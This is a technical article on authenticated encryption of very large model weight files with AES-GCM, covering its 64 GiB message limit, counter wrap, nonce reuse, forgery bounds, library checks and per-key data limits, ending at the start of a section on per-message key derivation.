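# Authenticated encryption of very large model weight files: AES-GCM limits and segmented encryption

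## Authenticated encryption and the files that hold model weights

Authenticated encryption hides data and lets the reader detect any change to it. The most common cipher of this kind is AES-GCM. *AES256-GCM*, a manual page for the widely used cryptography library libsodium, attributes the cipher's popularity to TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections. It also warns that using AES-GCM safely outside TLS is tricky.

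A neural network's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model, so a company that sells access to a model has good reason to encrypt them on disk and in transit. TLS encrypts traffic in records of about 16 kilobytes, but a weight file can be a million times as large. AES-GCM accepts only about 64 gigabytes in a single message. A larger file can be split into pieces that are encrypted separately, but an attacker can then rearrange the pieces unless the file format authenticates their order.

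### Inputs and outputs

The US standard for AES-GCM comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Dworkin (2007), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, defines encryption as a function of a secret key and three further inputs:

- The plaintext is the data to hide.
- The nonce, which Dworkin calls an initialization vector or IV, is a value that must not repeat under one key. It is normally 96 bits long. It need not be secret, and most formats store it beside the ciphertext.
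- The associated data is data that the cipher authenticates but leaves readable, such as a file name or a shard number.

Encryption produces a ciphertext exactly as long as the plaintext, plus a tag, usually 16 bytes. To decrypt, the reader supplies the key, nonce, associated data, ciphertext and tag, and gets back either the whole plaintext or an error with no partial output or explanation. Decryption fails if the associated data doesn't match, even when the ciphertext is unchanged. For example, a file encrypted with the label "shard 3" won't decrypt if the reader supplies "shard 7".

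### AES-GCM step by step

AES is a block cipher. Each key defines a mapping from 16-byte blocks to 16-byte blocks that looks random to anyone without the key. Galois/Counter Mode (GCM), designed by David McGrew and John Viega, uses AES to provide authenticated encryption of long messages. With a 96-bit nonce, it works as follows.

1. Encrypt a block of 128 zero bits with AES. The result, H, is a secret value that depends only on the key.
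2. Append a 32-bit counter to the nonce and set the counter to 1. This block, J₀, is set aside for the tag.
3. Raise the counter to 2 and encrypt the block with AES, then do the same with 3, 4 and so on. The outputs, joined end to end, are the keystream. XOR the keystream with the plaintext to get the ciphertext.
4. Line up the associated data and the ciphertext, each padded with zeros to a whole number of blocks, and add one last block that records their two lengths. Compress all of this into a single block S with a function called GHASH.
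5. Encrypt J₀ with AES and XOR the result with S. That is the tag.

GHASH is a polynomial. Call its input blocks X₁ to Xₘ. Then

S = X₁·Hᵐ ⊕ X₂·Hᵐ⁻¹ ⊕ … ⊕ Xₘ·H

where ⊕ is XOR and the multiplication takes place in a finite field with 2¹²⁸ elements, so that every product is again a 16-byte block. With one block of associated data A, two blocks of ciphertext C₁ and C₂, and the length block L, the sum is A·H⁴ ⊕ C₁·H³ ⊕ C₂·H² ⊕ L·H. Software never computes the powers one by one. It starts from zero, XORs in the next block, multiplies by H, and repeats, which takes one multiplication per block and almost no memory. For a 17 GB file the polynomial has more than a billion terms.

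The last step masks S by XORing it with the encrypted J₀, because GHASH is not a secure hash by itself. Someone who saw the unmasked S and the ciphertext would have a polynomial equation whose only unknown is H, and could solve it to get a short list of candidates for H.

This is also why a nonce must not repeat. Two messages encrypted under the same key and nonce have the same mask, so XORing their tags cancels the mask and leaves an equation in H. An attacker who finds H can forge tags. The messages also share a keystream, so XORing their ciphertexts gives the XOR of their plaintexts. For a model encrypted before and after extra training, that would show exactly which weights had changed. Dworkin considers the rule against repeated nonces almost as important as keeping the key secret.

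### No plaintext before the tag

Decryption generates the same keystream and XORs it with the ciphertext. This produces plaintext from any input without an error, so the reader can detect an altered file only by checking the tag.

The alterations can be precise, because flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if a weight is 0.5 in the 16-bit format BF16, flipping the top bit of its exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. An attacker who knows where a weight is in the file can do this without knowing the key or the weight's value. An attacker who knows the plaintext P at some position can replace it with any P′ of the same length by XORing P ⊕ P′ into the ciphertext. This is realistic because the headers of weight files are easy to guess.

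An attacker who can send altered ciphertext and see the decrypted result can also read the original file. XORing the altered ciphertext with that result gives the keystream, which decrypts the original. Günther, Thomson and Wood (2026) state in *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms*, an Internet-Draft, that a cipher in counter mode cannot guarantee confidentiality once integrity is lost.

A reader must therefore not use, display or pass on any plaintext before verifying the tag. The developers of libsodium built this rule into their library, which verifies the whole message before decrypting any of it.

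The rule is no noticeable burden for a 16-kilobyte record, but it is a nuisance for a 17 GB file under one tag, because the tag depends on every block and the reader can't check it until the last byte has arrived.

The reader can decrypt the data as it arrives but release none of it until the check at the end. This takes a 17 GB buffer, in memory or in a temporary file that no other program opens before then.

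Or the reader can go through the file twice, first to compute GHASH and compare the tag, then to decrypt. Dworkin explicitly allows the check to come first. This needs little memory but doubles the reading. It is safe only over a copy that the attacker can't reach, because anyone who can alter the storage between the two passes can present the true file to the first and a changed one to the second.

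Many programs do neither, releasing plaintext as they decrypt it and checking the tag only at the end. A loader that works this way may already have copied altered weights to a GPU by the time the check fails.

Cryptographers have known about this conflict for a long time. Hoang, Reyhanitabar and colleagues (2018), in *Online Authenticated-Encryption and its Nonce-Reuse Misuse-Resistance*, recount how the programmer Stephen Touset asked the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein for a streaming interface to an authenticated cipher. Bernstein answered that one should never release decrypted plaintext before verifying it. Hoang and colleagues doubt that encrypting on the fly helps much if the recipient must still buffer the entire ciphertext. They propose dividing the message into segments, each with its own tag, so that the recipient can check and release one segment at a time.

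### How weights are stored

Developers save a model's weights as a checkpoint, which is either a single file or several files called shards. The weights are grouped into tensors, which are arrays of numbers such as the matrix of one layer. When a checkpoint is split into shards, an index file lists which shard holds each tensor.

A common file format for model weights is safetensors, from Hugging Face, which runs the largest public site for sharing models. PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes it as a replacement for the older pickle format, which could run hidden code when someone loaded a file. In Hugging Face's specification, a safetensors file starts with 8 bytes that give the header's length in bytes, N. The header follows as JSON text, and the raw tensor data comes after it. For each tensor, the header records the number type, the shape, and two offsets, BEGIN and END, that mark where its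 data begins and ends. The offsets count from the end of the header, so the tensor's data starts at byte 8 + N + BEGIN of the file.

Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* uses an example from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. One tensor, h.10.ln_1.weight, holds 768 numbers of 4 bytes each, and its start and end offsets are 223,154,176 and 223,157,248, which are 3,072 bytes apart. A program can fetch the first 8 bytes of the file over the network, then the header, then only those 3,072 bytes. Loaders depend on being able to read part of a file this way. Hugging Face's *Safetensors* shows how to load a single slice of a tensor, which is useful when several GPUs each need a different part of the model.

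If one tag covers the whole file, the reader has to run GHASH over all of it, some 548 million bytes, before trusting those 3,072 bytes. Counter mode itself would let the reader jump straight to them and decrypt them, since the keystream for any block depends only on the key, the nonce and the block's position.

### How large the files are

File sizes can be given in decimal or binary units, and the difference matters for files this large. A gigabyte (GB) is 10⁹ bytes and a terabyte (TB) is 10¹² bytes. A gibibyte (GiB) is 2³⁰ bytes, about 7% more than a gigabyte, and a tebibyte (TiB) is 2⁴⁰ bytes, about 10% more than a terabyte. Dworkin's "64 gigabytes" are gibibytes, so the limit is about 68.7 GB.

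Companies that keep their weights private don't publish file sizes, but open-weight models give a fair idea. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights). A July 2026 copy of its Hugging Face repository takes up 1.56 TB, with the weights split into 96 shards. The first shard is 2.34 GB, and most of the others are between 16.6 and 17 GB. Moonshot stores most of the weights at about 4 bits each, which accounts for roughly 1.4 TB. At 16 bits per weight, a common precision for models before compression, the same parameters would take up 5.6 TB.

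Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.7 Code*, a smaller model for programming, comes in 64 shards, typically of 9.81 GB, with a 23.6 MB index file. The newest large model in the family is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were posted on Hugging Face in early November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the same number as K3, so the model's files should be about as large as K3's at the same precision.

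Shards of 10 to 17 GB fit comfortably within one AES-GCM message, but only by coincidence. Safetensors allows much larger shards, and a tool that packs a whole checkpoint into one archive before encrypting it produces a file of a terabyte or more.

### The attacker

Throughout, the attacker can read and alter the ciphertext, in storage or on the network, but does not have the key. This could be an employee of a storage provider or an intruder with write access to a company's backups. The attacker can flip bits, cut a file short, swap two shards, or replace the current version with an older one. They know the software and the file format, and can probably guess most of the header.

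Security proofs assume an even stronger attacker. In the definitions that Günther and colleagues use, an attacker trying to break confidentiality can obtain the encryption of any plaintext they choose, and one trying to break integrity can also submit their own ciphertexts for decryption. The proofs put an upper bound on the attacker's advantage, which is roughly the chance of succeeding beyond what guessing would achieve.

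Encryption can't stop an attacker from deleting a file, though a reader should notice the loss. It also doesn't hide the file's length, and with AES-GCM, anyone who can guess the precision of the weights can use that length to estimate the number of parameters. It doesn't protect against an intruder on the machine that runs the model, where the weights are decrypted in memory. That last gap may well matter most for weight theft, but closing it requires other defences.

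### A 1 TiB checkpoint

The running example is a checkpoint of exactly 1 TiB, a round number chosen to make the limits easier to follow, stored either as one file or as 16 shards of 64 GiB. It would hold about 550 billion parameters at 16 bits per weight, or about 2.2 trillion at 4 bits. It is somewhat smaller in total than Kimi K3, but its shards are four times as large.

| | Bytes | GB | GiB | AES blocks |
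| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example checkpoint | 2⁴⁰ | 1,099.5 | 1,024 | 2³⁶ |
| Example shard | 2³⁶ | 68.7 | 64 | 2³² |
| Kimi K3, whole repository | 1.56 × 10¹² | 1,560 | 1,453 | 9.75 × 10¹⁰ |
| Kimi K3, typical shard | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ | 17 | 15.8 | 1.06 × 10⁹ |

The shard size is deliberately awkward. The counter in AES-GCM has 32 bits, and a 64 GiB shard contains 2³² blocks.

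## Checking a file against the 64 GB limit of AES-GCM

AES-GCM can't use every value of its counter for data. With a 96-bit nonce, the counter can run from 0 to 4,294,967,295. The value 1 goes to the tag and data starts at 2, so the counter would reach 0 only by wrapping round. That leaves 2³² − 2 values for data, one per block:

(2³² − 2) × 16 bytes = 2³⁶ − 32 bytes = 68,719,476,704 bytes

Dworkin states the same limit as 2³⁹ − 256 bits. The limit applies only to the plaintext. Associated data uses no keystream, so the standard allows more of it, up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bits.

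A file fits in one message if its exact length in bytes is no greater than that number. The example shard has 68,719,476,736 bytes, so it is 32 bytes, or two blocks, too long. The 1 TiB file is about 16 times the limit. Splitting it into 16 messages of the maximum length would leave 512 bytes over, so it would need 17 messages. Kimi K3's whole repository, packed into one archive, would be nearly 23 times the limit.

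A rounded size isn't precise enough near the limit, because a program that displays one decimal place will show 64.0 GiB for both the longest permitted file and the example shard. Storage services won't reject a file for exceeding the limit either. Amazon's S3 now accepts single objects of up to 50 TB, according to StorageNewsletter's *AWS re:Invent 2025* (2025), more than 700 times what AES-GCM can encrypt in one message.

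The AES-GCM limit is 2³⁶ − 32 bytes (64 GiB minus 32 bytes), but even specialists get it slightly wrong. RFC 5116, which defines AES-GCM for use in internet protocols, gives the maximum as 2³⁶ − 31 bytes, an error Smith (2017) pointed out in *RFC Errata*. Langley's *crypto/cipher*, a change that added a length check to the Go programming language, describes the limit as 64 GiB minus 64 bytes, although the code enforces the correct limit.

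Reading the limit as bytes instead of bits is a bigger mistake, because it makes the limit look eight times as large. In *aes/gcm maximum plaintext size; handling of large files*, Deere (2025) asked other users of Crypto++, a C++ encryption library, why the library had rejected a 75 GB file. Deere had read the figure 2³⁹ − 256 as bytes, which would allow almost 550 GB. Another user, Jeffrey Walton, replied that the figure is in bits. The Rust library ring has a test for this, visible on Docs.rs, which multiplies its byte limit by eight and compares the result with NIST's figure. AWS puts "BITS" in the name of the constant for this limit in its PHP library.

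### When the counter wraps

The standard defines the counter's increment modulo 2³², so 0 follows 4,294,967,295. Suppose a program ignores the limit and encrypts a long file as one message. The keystream then starts to repeat around the 64 GiB mark:

| Position in the file (bytes) | Counter value | Earlier use of that value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2³⁶ − 48 | 4,294,967,295 | None |
| 2³⁶ − 32 | 0 | None |
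| 2³⁶ − 16 | 1 | Mask for the tag |
| 2³⁶ | 2 | Bytes 0 to 15 of the file |
| 2³⁶ + 16 | 3 | Bytes 16 to 31 of the file |

The 64 GiB shard ends at the third row. Its last 16 bytes of weights share a keystream block with the tag, and the rest of the file is unaffected. In the 1 TiB file, each counter value is used 16 times, so every byte shares its keystream with 15 others, at distances that are multiples of 64 GiB.

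A counter value of 0 is harmless unless the nonce is also all zeros. In that case, the nonce and counter together form a block of 128 zero bits, which encrypts to H, the secret value used to compute every tag under that key. A program that numbers its nonces from zero would have this problem with its first shard. Anyone who knew the 16 bytes of plaintext at that position could recover H by XORing them with the ciphertext.

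There is no visible error when the counter wraps, because GHASH can process a ciphertext over the limit and the length block can hold its length. The same faulty program will therefore decrypt the file correctly and accept the tag, so a test that encrypts a file, decrypts it and compares the result with the original will pass.

Some code makes a different mistake and lets the counter carry over into the nonce. The keystream doesn't repeat within the file, but it runs into the next nonce's keystream. If a checkpoint's shards have consecutive nonces, the last block of one 64 GiB shard is encrypted with the same mask as the next shard's tag. Linux kernel developers warn in a code comment that such a carry could cause nonce reuse, which "must be avoided at all cost". They include no test for it because the integer type that holds the message length can't represent a message that long.

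The counter can also wrap in a short message if the nonce isn't 96 bits long. AES-GCM then hashes the nonce to get the first counter block, so the counter may start close to its maximum. Libgcrypt, the cryptographic library used by the encryption program GnuPG, handled this case differently from the standard. GnuPG's *Fix incorrect counter overflow handling for GCM* includes a report from Clemens Lang that libgcrypt gave wrong results for some data that OpenSSL had encrypted.

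### What repeated keystream reveals about weights

A wrapped counter repeats the keystream within one file, just as a repeated nonce repeats it between two files, so the XOR of the ciphertexts gives the XOR of the plaintexts. In a wrapped 1 TiB file, 16 stretches of 64 GiB are encrypted with the same keystream. An attacker who knows the plaintext at some position in one stretch can recover the plaintext at the same position in the other 15. If the file begins with a safetensors header, the attacker can probably guess much of it. A fully known 100 kB header would expose 100 kB of weights in each of the other 15 stretches, or about 750,000 16-bit weights in all. A company that fine-tunes a public model and leaves some layers unchanged would expose much more, because the attacker can copy those layers from the public version.

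That much follows directly from the XOR, but how much an attacker could recover without knowing any of the 16 stretches has to be inferred from the number format. A BF16 weight has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. Most trained weights are small, so their exponents fall in a narrow range. For each position, the attacker could try all 65,536 possible values of the two keystream bytes and keep those that turn all 16 ciphertexts into plausible weights. This should reveal most of the exponents, and so the rough size of each weight. It should also show which of the 16 weights have the same sign. The fraction bits look almost random and would probably stay hidden. It is unclear whether such rough values are enough to rebuild a useful model. Weights stored at 4 bits are spread more evenly over the possible values, so the same method should reveal less about them.

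### How a repeated nonce allows forgery

Repeating a nonce under the same key also exposes H, whatever the length of the files. The smallest case is two one-block messages with no associated data, with ciphertexts C and C′ and tags T and T′. The mask and the length block are the same for both, so they cancel:

T ⊕ T′ = (C ⊕ C′)·H²

The attacker divides by C ⊕ C′ and takes the square root, which is unique in this field, to get H. Longer messages give an equation of higher degree that may have several solutions, and the attacker then has to find out which one is H.

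With H, the attacker can compute S, the GHASH value, for any ciphertext. XORing a genuine tag with the S of its ciphertext gives the mask for that nonce, and XORing the mask with the S of an altered ciphertext gives a valid tag. Dworkin points out that the reader usually can't detect the forgery by checking for a repeated nonce.

H depends only on the key, so a single repeated nonce lets the attacker forge every file under that key, including files whose nonces were unique. At first, only the messages that share a nonce lose confidentiality, because they also share a keystream.

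Nonces are easy to repeat when encrypting model weights. A program that uses the shard number as the nonce will repeat every nonce when it encrypts the next version of the model under the same key. Encrypting a terabyte also takes long enough that the job may crash and restart, and a nonce counter held only in memory would then start again from an old value. Dworkin requires that a loss of power must not cause nonces to repeat, and suggests saving a counter value to disk that is always ahead of the one in use.

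The wrapped 64 GiB shard is open to forgery too, even though its nonce occurs only once. An attacker who knows the last 16 bytes of plaintext can recover the mask, and then S. That gives an equation for H with more than four billion terms. Solving it would take a lot of computation, but is probably feasible on a big server.

Longer messages are easier to forge, even without any such mistake. Dworkin describes an attack that forges a message of n blocks with a probability of about n/2ᵗ, where t is the tag length in bits. For the longest message GCM allows, that probability is about 2⁻⁹⁶ with a 128-bit tag, which is negligible, and about one in four billion with a 64-bit tag. A 32-bit tag would give no protection at that length.

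### How libraries enforce the limit

The main libraries stop a program before the counter wraps, but they do it in different ways.

GnuTLS, a library for secure network connections, has checked for this limit since 2022. Ueno (2022), in *cipher*, added a running total of the bytes encrypted, which resets whenever the program sets a new key or nonce. If the total would pass 2³⁶ − 32 bytes, the library returns an error. Ueno had to add the check to several versions of the code, one for each kind of processor. To test it without 64 GB of data, Ueno wrote a test that encrypts 128 bytes, then tries to encrypt a further 2³⁶ − 32 bytes from an invalid memory address. The library returns the error at once if the check works and crashes on the first block if it doesn't. The check applies only to encryption, so it doesn't stop GnuTLS from decrypting an overlong file that faulty software produced.

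OpenSSL checks the limit during both encryption and decryption. In the Flutter project's copy of its source code, both functions return −1 and write no output for a call that would take the total past the limit. The calling program has to check the return value. A program that encrypts in place, overwriting each piece of plaintext in memory with its ciphertext, could save the rest of the file unencrypted if it ignored the error.

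Go's standard library halts the program with a "message too large" error if a file is over the limit during encryption. During decryption, it returns the same error for an overlong file as for an altered one, so an operator could mistake one for the other. Langley considered the limit very hard to reach in Go because the program has to hold the whole message in memory.

Java's limit is much lower, at about 2 GB. Its developers explain why in a source code comment, copied on yawk.at. They note that the standard allows 2³⁶ − 32 bytes and that a longer message would leak plaintext. But Java returns decrypted data only after checking the tag, and all in one array, which can hold at most 2,147,483,647 bytes. A typical Kimi K3 shard is about eight times that size, though well within the AES-GCM limit.

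Amazon offers a client that encrypts files before uploading them to S3. According to AWS's *Supported encryption algorithms*, version 3 by default holds each decrypted object in memory until it has checked the tag, and the Java implementation sets a maximum object size for this mode. Users can switch to streaming, which releases plaintext before the check, but AWS recommends against it.

### Ciphers that accept longer messages

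Someone with a file that is too long for AES-GCM might look for a cipher with a higher limit.

| Cipher | Longest message | 64 GiB shard | 1 TiB file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AES-GCM | 2³⁶ − 32 bytes | 32 bytes too long | Too long |
| AES-GCM-SIV | 2³⁶ bytes | Fits exactly | Too long |
| ChaCha20-Poly1305 (32-bit counter) | 2³⁸ − 64 bytes | Fits | Too long |
| AEGIS-128L and AEGIS-256 | 2⁶¹ − 1 bytes | Fits | Fits |

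AES-GCM-SIV, specified in RFC 8452, computes the tag first and takes the counter's starting value from it. One bit always differs between the block that produces the tag and the blocks that produce the keystream, so they can't coincide and all 2³² counter values are available for data. The cipher also tolerates some nonce reuse, as Günther and colleagues note. But encryption takes two passes over the file, and the reader has to decrypt before checking the tag, because the tag covers the plaintext instead of the ciphertext.

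ChaCha20-Poly1305 is a common alternative to AES-GCM in TLS. It also has a 32-bit counter, but its blocks are 64 bytes long. One block is reserved for the authentication key, which leaves (2³² − 1) × 64 bytes, or just under 256 GiB. Walton recommended that Deere use an older version of ChaCha20, which has a 64-bit counter and no practical limit. NIST's planned wider variant of GCM would also have a 64-bit counter, but its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) did not include a draft of the standard.

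Walton also suggested AES in plain counter mode, and another user mentioned XTS, a mode for encrypting disks. Both can handle a 75 GB file, but neither produces a tag, so an attacker could alter the weights without detection.

AEGIS allows a single message about two million times the size of the 1 TiB checkpoint. But a checkpoint encrypted as one message would have only one tag, so the reader would have to hold a tebibyte of unverified plaintext or read the file twice. Loading one small tensor would mean checking the whole file first, which takes almost two minutes at 10 GB per second. If the check failed, the reader wouldn't know which part was damaged.

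Java users have run into this with ChaCha20-Poly1305. In an experiment recorded by OpenJDK, the project that develops Java, encryption worked up to the cipher's limit of 256 GB but decryption failed after 2 GB, so a Java program can encrypt a 200 GB file that it can't decrypt. In an open bug report to OpenJDK, a user with 32 GB of memory describes the same failure, with memory filling up during decryption until the program crashes.

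Tony Stead, another participant in the Crypto++ discussion, proposed dividing the file into blocks and giving each its own nonce, made from a base value and the block's number. A program could then decrypt and verify one block without reading the others.

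## Working out how much data one key may encrypt

Splitting the 1 TiB checkpoint into segments keeps every message well below 64 GiB, but each segment is then a separate encryption under the same key. Three risks grow with the number of segments and the amount of data:

- Two randomly chosen nonces may turn out to be the same.
- An attacker may see enough ciphertext to tell AES's output apart from random bytes.
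- An attacker may get enough attempts to forge a segment.

Each risk has its own formula, so a key has three separate limits. Going slightly over one raises the risk only gradually, whereas a wrapped counter causes a sudden failure. Someone therefore has to decide how much risk to accept.

### Random nonces

Any q encryptions form about q²/2 pairs, and two random 96-bit nonces coincide with probability 2⁻⁹⁶, so the chance of at least one repeat is about q²/2⁹⁷. Gueron (2026), in *Double Nonce Derive Key AES-GCM (DNDK-GCM)*, notes that this estimate is nearly exact. NIST's 2007 standard requires the chance of a repeat to stay at or below 2⁻³², about one in four billion. That would allow 2³²·⁵ encryptions, but the standard sets a slightly lower cap of 2³² encryptions per key, where the chance of a repeat is 2⁻³³.

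The cap covers every machine that uses the key. If 16 machines each encrypt one shard, their segments all count towards the same total, as do any segments that a job encrypts again after a crash.

Programs that number their nonces are exempt, provided the nonces are 96 bits long. NIST suggests using the first 32 bits to identify the device or context and the remaining 64 as a counter. For a checkpoint, the first field could hold the shard number and the second the segment number. Nonces then repeat only if the program uses the same pair of numbers twice under one key.

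Libsodium's developers recommend choosing a random nonce only for the first message under a key and counting up from there. A program that can't carry the count over from one file to the next could instead choose a new random starting point for each file. Two files then share a nonce only if their runs of nonces overlap. For k files of m segments each, the chance of any overlap is about k²m/2⁹⁶. With 4,096 files of about a million segments each, this is 2⁻⁵², compared with a 2⁻³³ chance of a repeat if every nonce were random. NIST allows this method but still classes the nonces as random, so the cap of 2³² encryptions applies.

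### The total amount of data

AES never maps two different inputs to the same output under one key, so all the keystream blocks are different, whereas truly random 16-byte blocks would eventually repeat by chance. This gives an attacker a little information. Someone who knows 2³⁶ keystream blocks can rule out those 2³⁶ values, out of 2¹²⁸, for any other keystream block, and can therefore rule out the same number of guesses at the plaintext of that block.

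Günther and colleagues bound the attacker's advantage by

(s + q + 1)² / 2¹²⁹

where s is the number of 16-byte blocks in all the messages together and q is the number of messages. The q and the 1 are there because AES also produces a mask for each tag and the secret value H. The formula assumes that nonces never repeat and that AES itself has no weakness. It comes from a 2012 proof by Tetsu Iwata, Keisuke Ohashi and Kazuhiko Minematsu, who corrected the original proof by the designers of GCM.

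The 1 TiB checkpoint has 2³⁶ blocks, which gives an attacker an advantage of about 2⁻⁵⁷. The segment size makes almost no difference. The risk grows with the square of the total number of blocks, so encrypting ten times as much data makes it a hundred times greater.

How much data a key may encrypt depends mostly on how much risk is acceptable. TLS aims for a risk of 2⁻⁶⁰, according to Günther and colleagues, who use 2⁻⁵⁰ in their own example. AWS requires less than 2⁻³² by default. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, allows 2⁵⁹ blocks per key, according to Ericsson's *Comments on NIST SP 800-38D* (2025). In its standard, NIST calls 2⁶⁴ blocks a reasonable limit for most applications, at which the formula gives an advantage of one half.

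| Limit | Advantage | Data under one key | 1 TiB checkpoints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TLS target | 2⁻⁶⁰ | 389 GB | About a third of one |
| Example by Günther and colleagues | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 12.4 TB | 11 |
| AWS default | 2⁻³² | 6.4 PB | 5,793 |
| ANSSI | 2⁻¹¹ | 9.2 million TB | 8.4 million |
| NIST's suggestion | 2⁻¹ | 295 million TB | 268 million |

The highest limit is about 760 million times the lowest, although all five follow from the same formula.

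### Where libsodium's 350 GB comes from

The libsodium manual page for AES-GCM advises against encrypting more than about 350 GB in total under one key. This is separate from the 64 GiB limit on a single message. In *AEAD encryption limitations*, alexanderzjs asked the project how to calculate the 350 GB limit. The reply pointed to a document on usage limits and added that AES-GCM's low limits are fine for TLS, which uses 16 KB messages and changes keys, but make the cipher unsafe for general use.

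libsodium's figure probably comes from *Limits on Authenticated Encryption Use in TLS*, where Luykx and Paterson calculated how many full-sized TLS records a key can encrypt at various levels of risk. For a risk of 2⁻⁶⁰, they got 2²⁴·⁵ records of 16 KiB, which is 0.3887 TB, or 362 GiB. Rounding that down gives libsodium's figure. The libsodium manual says the limit varies with message size, but the formula adds only one block per message, so the total hardly changes for messages longer than a kilobyte.

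A different page of the same manual, libsodium's *AEAD constructions*, assumes a risk of 2⁻³² and allows about 2³⁸ messages of 16 KB, or 4.5 PB in total. This is about 13,000 times the 350 GB given earlier, and both figures are correct for the risk they assume. The 1 TiB checkpoint needs four keys under the 350 GB advice, but one key could encrypt thousands of such checkpoints under the 4.5 PB limit.

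### Forgery attempts

For forgery, Günther and colleagues give a bound of

2v(L + 1) / 2¹²⁸

where v is the number of attempts and L is the length of the longest message in blocks, including its associated data. A single attempt against a 4 KiB segment succeeds with a probability of at most about 2⁻¹¹⁹. For a 1 MiB segment the bound is 2⁻¹¹¹.

The formula holds only while the blocks, messages and attempts add up to less than 2⁶⁴. Even 2⁶⁴ attempts against 1 MiB segments would give at most a 2⁻⁴⁷ chance of a forgery. A reader that checks 10 GB per second gets through about 9,500 of these segments per second, so it would need about 60 million years to check 2⁶⁴ of them. With full 16-byte tags, a key is very unlikely to reach its limit on forgery attempts.

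The bound covers only the first successful forgery, though. NIST warns that each success leaks information about H and makes further forgeries more likely, and that the attacker may eventually learn H completely. NIST therefore recommends monitoring failed checks and, if necessary, limiting how many are allowed for each key. Failed checks on stored model weights should be rare enough for someone to investigate each one.

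If tags are shortened to 64 bits, NIST limits the total number of decryptions per key, including successful ones. For 1 MiB segments, its table allows 2²³ decryptions. Loading the 1 TiB checkpoint takes 2²⁰, so the key would have to be replaced after eight loads.

The standard has no such limit for longer tags. Ericsson proposes adding one that would keep the maximum message length in bytes, multiplied by the number of encryptions and decryptions, below about 2⁶⁶. With 1 MiB segments, this would allow roughly 67 million loads of the example checkpoint.

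### Segment sizes for the 1 TiB checkpoint

With random nonces, the segment size decides how soon a key reaches 2³² encryptions.

| | 4 KiB | 64 KiB | 1 MiB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encryptions per checkpoint | 2²⁸ | 2²⁴ | 2²⁰ |
| Chance of a repeated nonce in one checkpoint | 2⁻⁴¹ | 2⁻⁴⁹ | 2⁻⁵⁷ |
| Checkpoints before 2³² encryptions | 16 | 256 | 4,096 |
| Chance of a repeated nonce by then | 2⁻³³ | 2⁻³³ | 2⁻³³ |
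| Advantage from the total data by then | 2⁻⁴⁹ | 2⁻⁴¹ | 2⁻³³ |

A training run that saves a checkpoint every hour would reach the encryption limit for one key in 16 hours with 4 KiB segments, and in just under six months with 1 MiB segments.

With 1 MiB segments, a key reaches its nonce limit and its total data limit at the same time, because q²/2⁹⁷ equals s²/2¹²⁹ when s is 2¹⁶ times q, and 2¹⁶ blocks of 16 bytes make 1 MiB. The key reaches the nonce limit first if segments are smaller and the data limit first if they are larger, so increasing the segment size beyond 1 MiB lets a key encrypt little more data.

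The two risks are equally likely at that point, but a repeated nonce would do far more damage. This difference is the core of Ericsson's case for stricter rules, which its cryptographer John Preuß Mattsson set out. A repeated nonce would reveal the XOR of two whole segments, or about eight million bits, and would probably let the attacker forge anything under that key. An attacker can learn very little from the lack of repeated blocks. Mattsson puts it at no more than s²/2¹²⁸, divided by the natural logarithm of 4. After 4,096 checkpoints, that is less than a billionth of a bit.

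Mattsson therefore asks NIST to forbid random nonces under a fixed key. For the total amount of data, Mattsson recommends ANSSI's limit of 2⁵⁹ blocks, at which an attacker could learn at most about 0.0007 bits, and calls the limits in TLS 1.3 and QUIC, another internet protocol, unnecessarily strict. Ericsson has a stake in the outcome because it also asks NIST to standardize GCM-SST, a modified GCM that Mattsson is helping to develop. But the argument about nonces doesn't depend on that proposal and seems right. For someone encrypting weights, a repeated nonce is a much bigger concern than going over 350 GB.

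### Attacks on many keys at once

A company that changes keys often gives an attacker many keys to aim at, and breaking any one of them may be enough. Günther and colleagues say that the single-key formulas must not be used in this case. Without a more precise result, the safe approach is to multiply the single-key advantage by the number of keys. For AES-GCM, they give a bound that covers confidentiality and forgery together:

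(q + v) × L × B / 2¹²⁷

Here q is the number of messages and v is the number of forgery attempts, both counted across all keys, and B is the largest number of blocks encrypted under any one key. Suppose a company encrypts 4,096 checkpoints of 1 TiB each in 1 MiB segments, and there are few forgery attempts.

| Keys | Blocks per key | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One for everything | 2⁴⁸ | 2⁻³¹ |
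| One per checkpoint | 2³⁶ | 2⁻⁴³ |
| One per segment | 2¹⁶ | 2⁻⁶³ |

Using more keys lowers the overall risk because each key encrypts less data. Doubling the number of checkpoints quadruples the risk if one key encrypts them all, but only doubles it if each checkpoint has its own key.

The formula applies only to some ways of choosing nonces, and many file formats use others. It covers protocols such as TLS 1.3, where each key comes with a secret random value that the program XORs into every nonce. It also covers nonces that combine a random part, fixed for each key, with a part that never repeats. It doesn't cover formats that choose a new random nonce for every segment, so their designers have to account for collisions separately. With one key per checkpoint, the chance that a nonce repeats within any of the 4,096 checkpoints is about 2⁻⁴⁵. The formula also doesn't cover formats that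 start counting from zero under every key. For these, multiplying the single-key advantage by 4,096 gives 2⁻⁴⁵ for confidentiality, which is still very low.

Predictable nonces matter more if the keys are only 128 bits long. An attacker who knows the same plaintext at the same position in many files, such as the start of a safetensors header, can test each guess against all the keys at once. Günther and colleagues estimate that 2⁸⁰ AES operations could cost less than a million dollars in 2025 and would find a single 128-bit key with a probability of 2⁻⁴⁸. The probability would rise to 2⁻³⁶ against 4,096 keys used with the same nonce, and to 2⁻¹⁶ (one in 65,536) against 2³² such keys. With 256-bit keys, the probability would be negligible even against 2³² keys.

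Luykx and Paterson are less cautious. They argue that having many keys helps an attacker only against AES itself, through this kind of search, and that their limits for GCM hold for any number of keys. The disagreement matters little for the example checkpoint, since even the more cautious approach leaves a wide margin.

### Deriving a fresh key for each message

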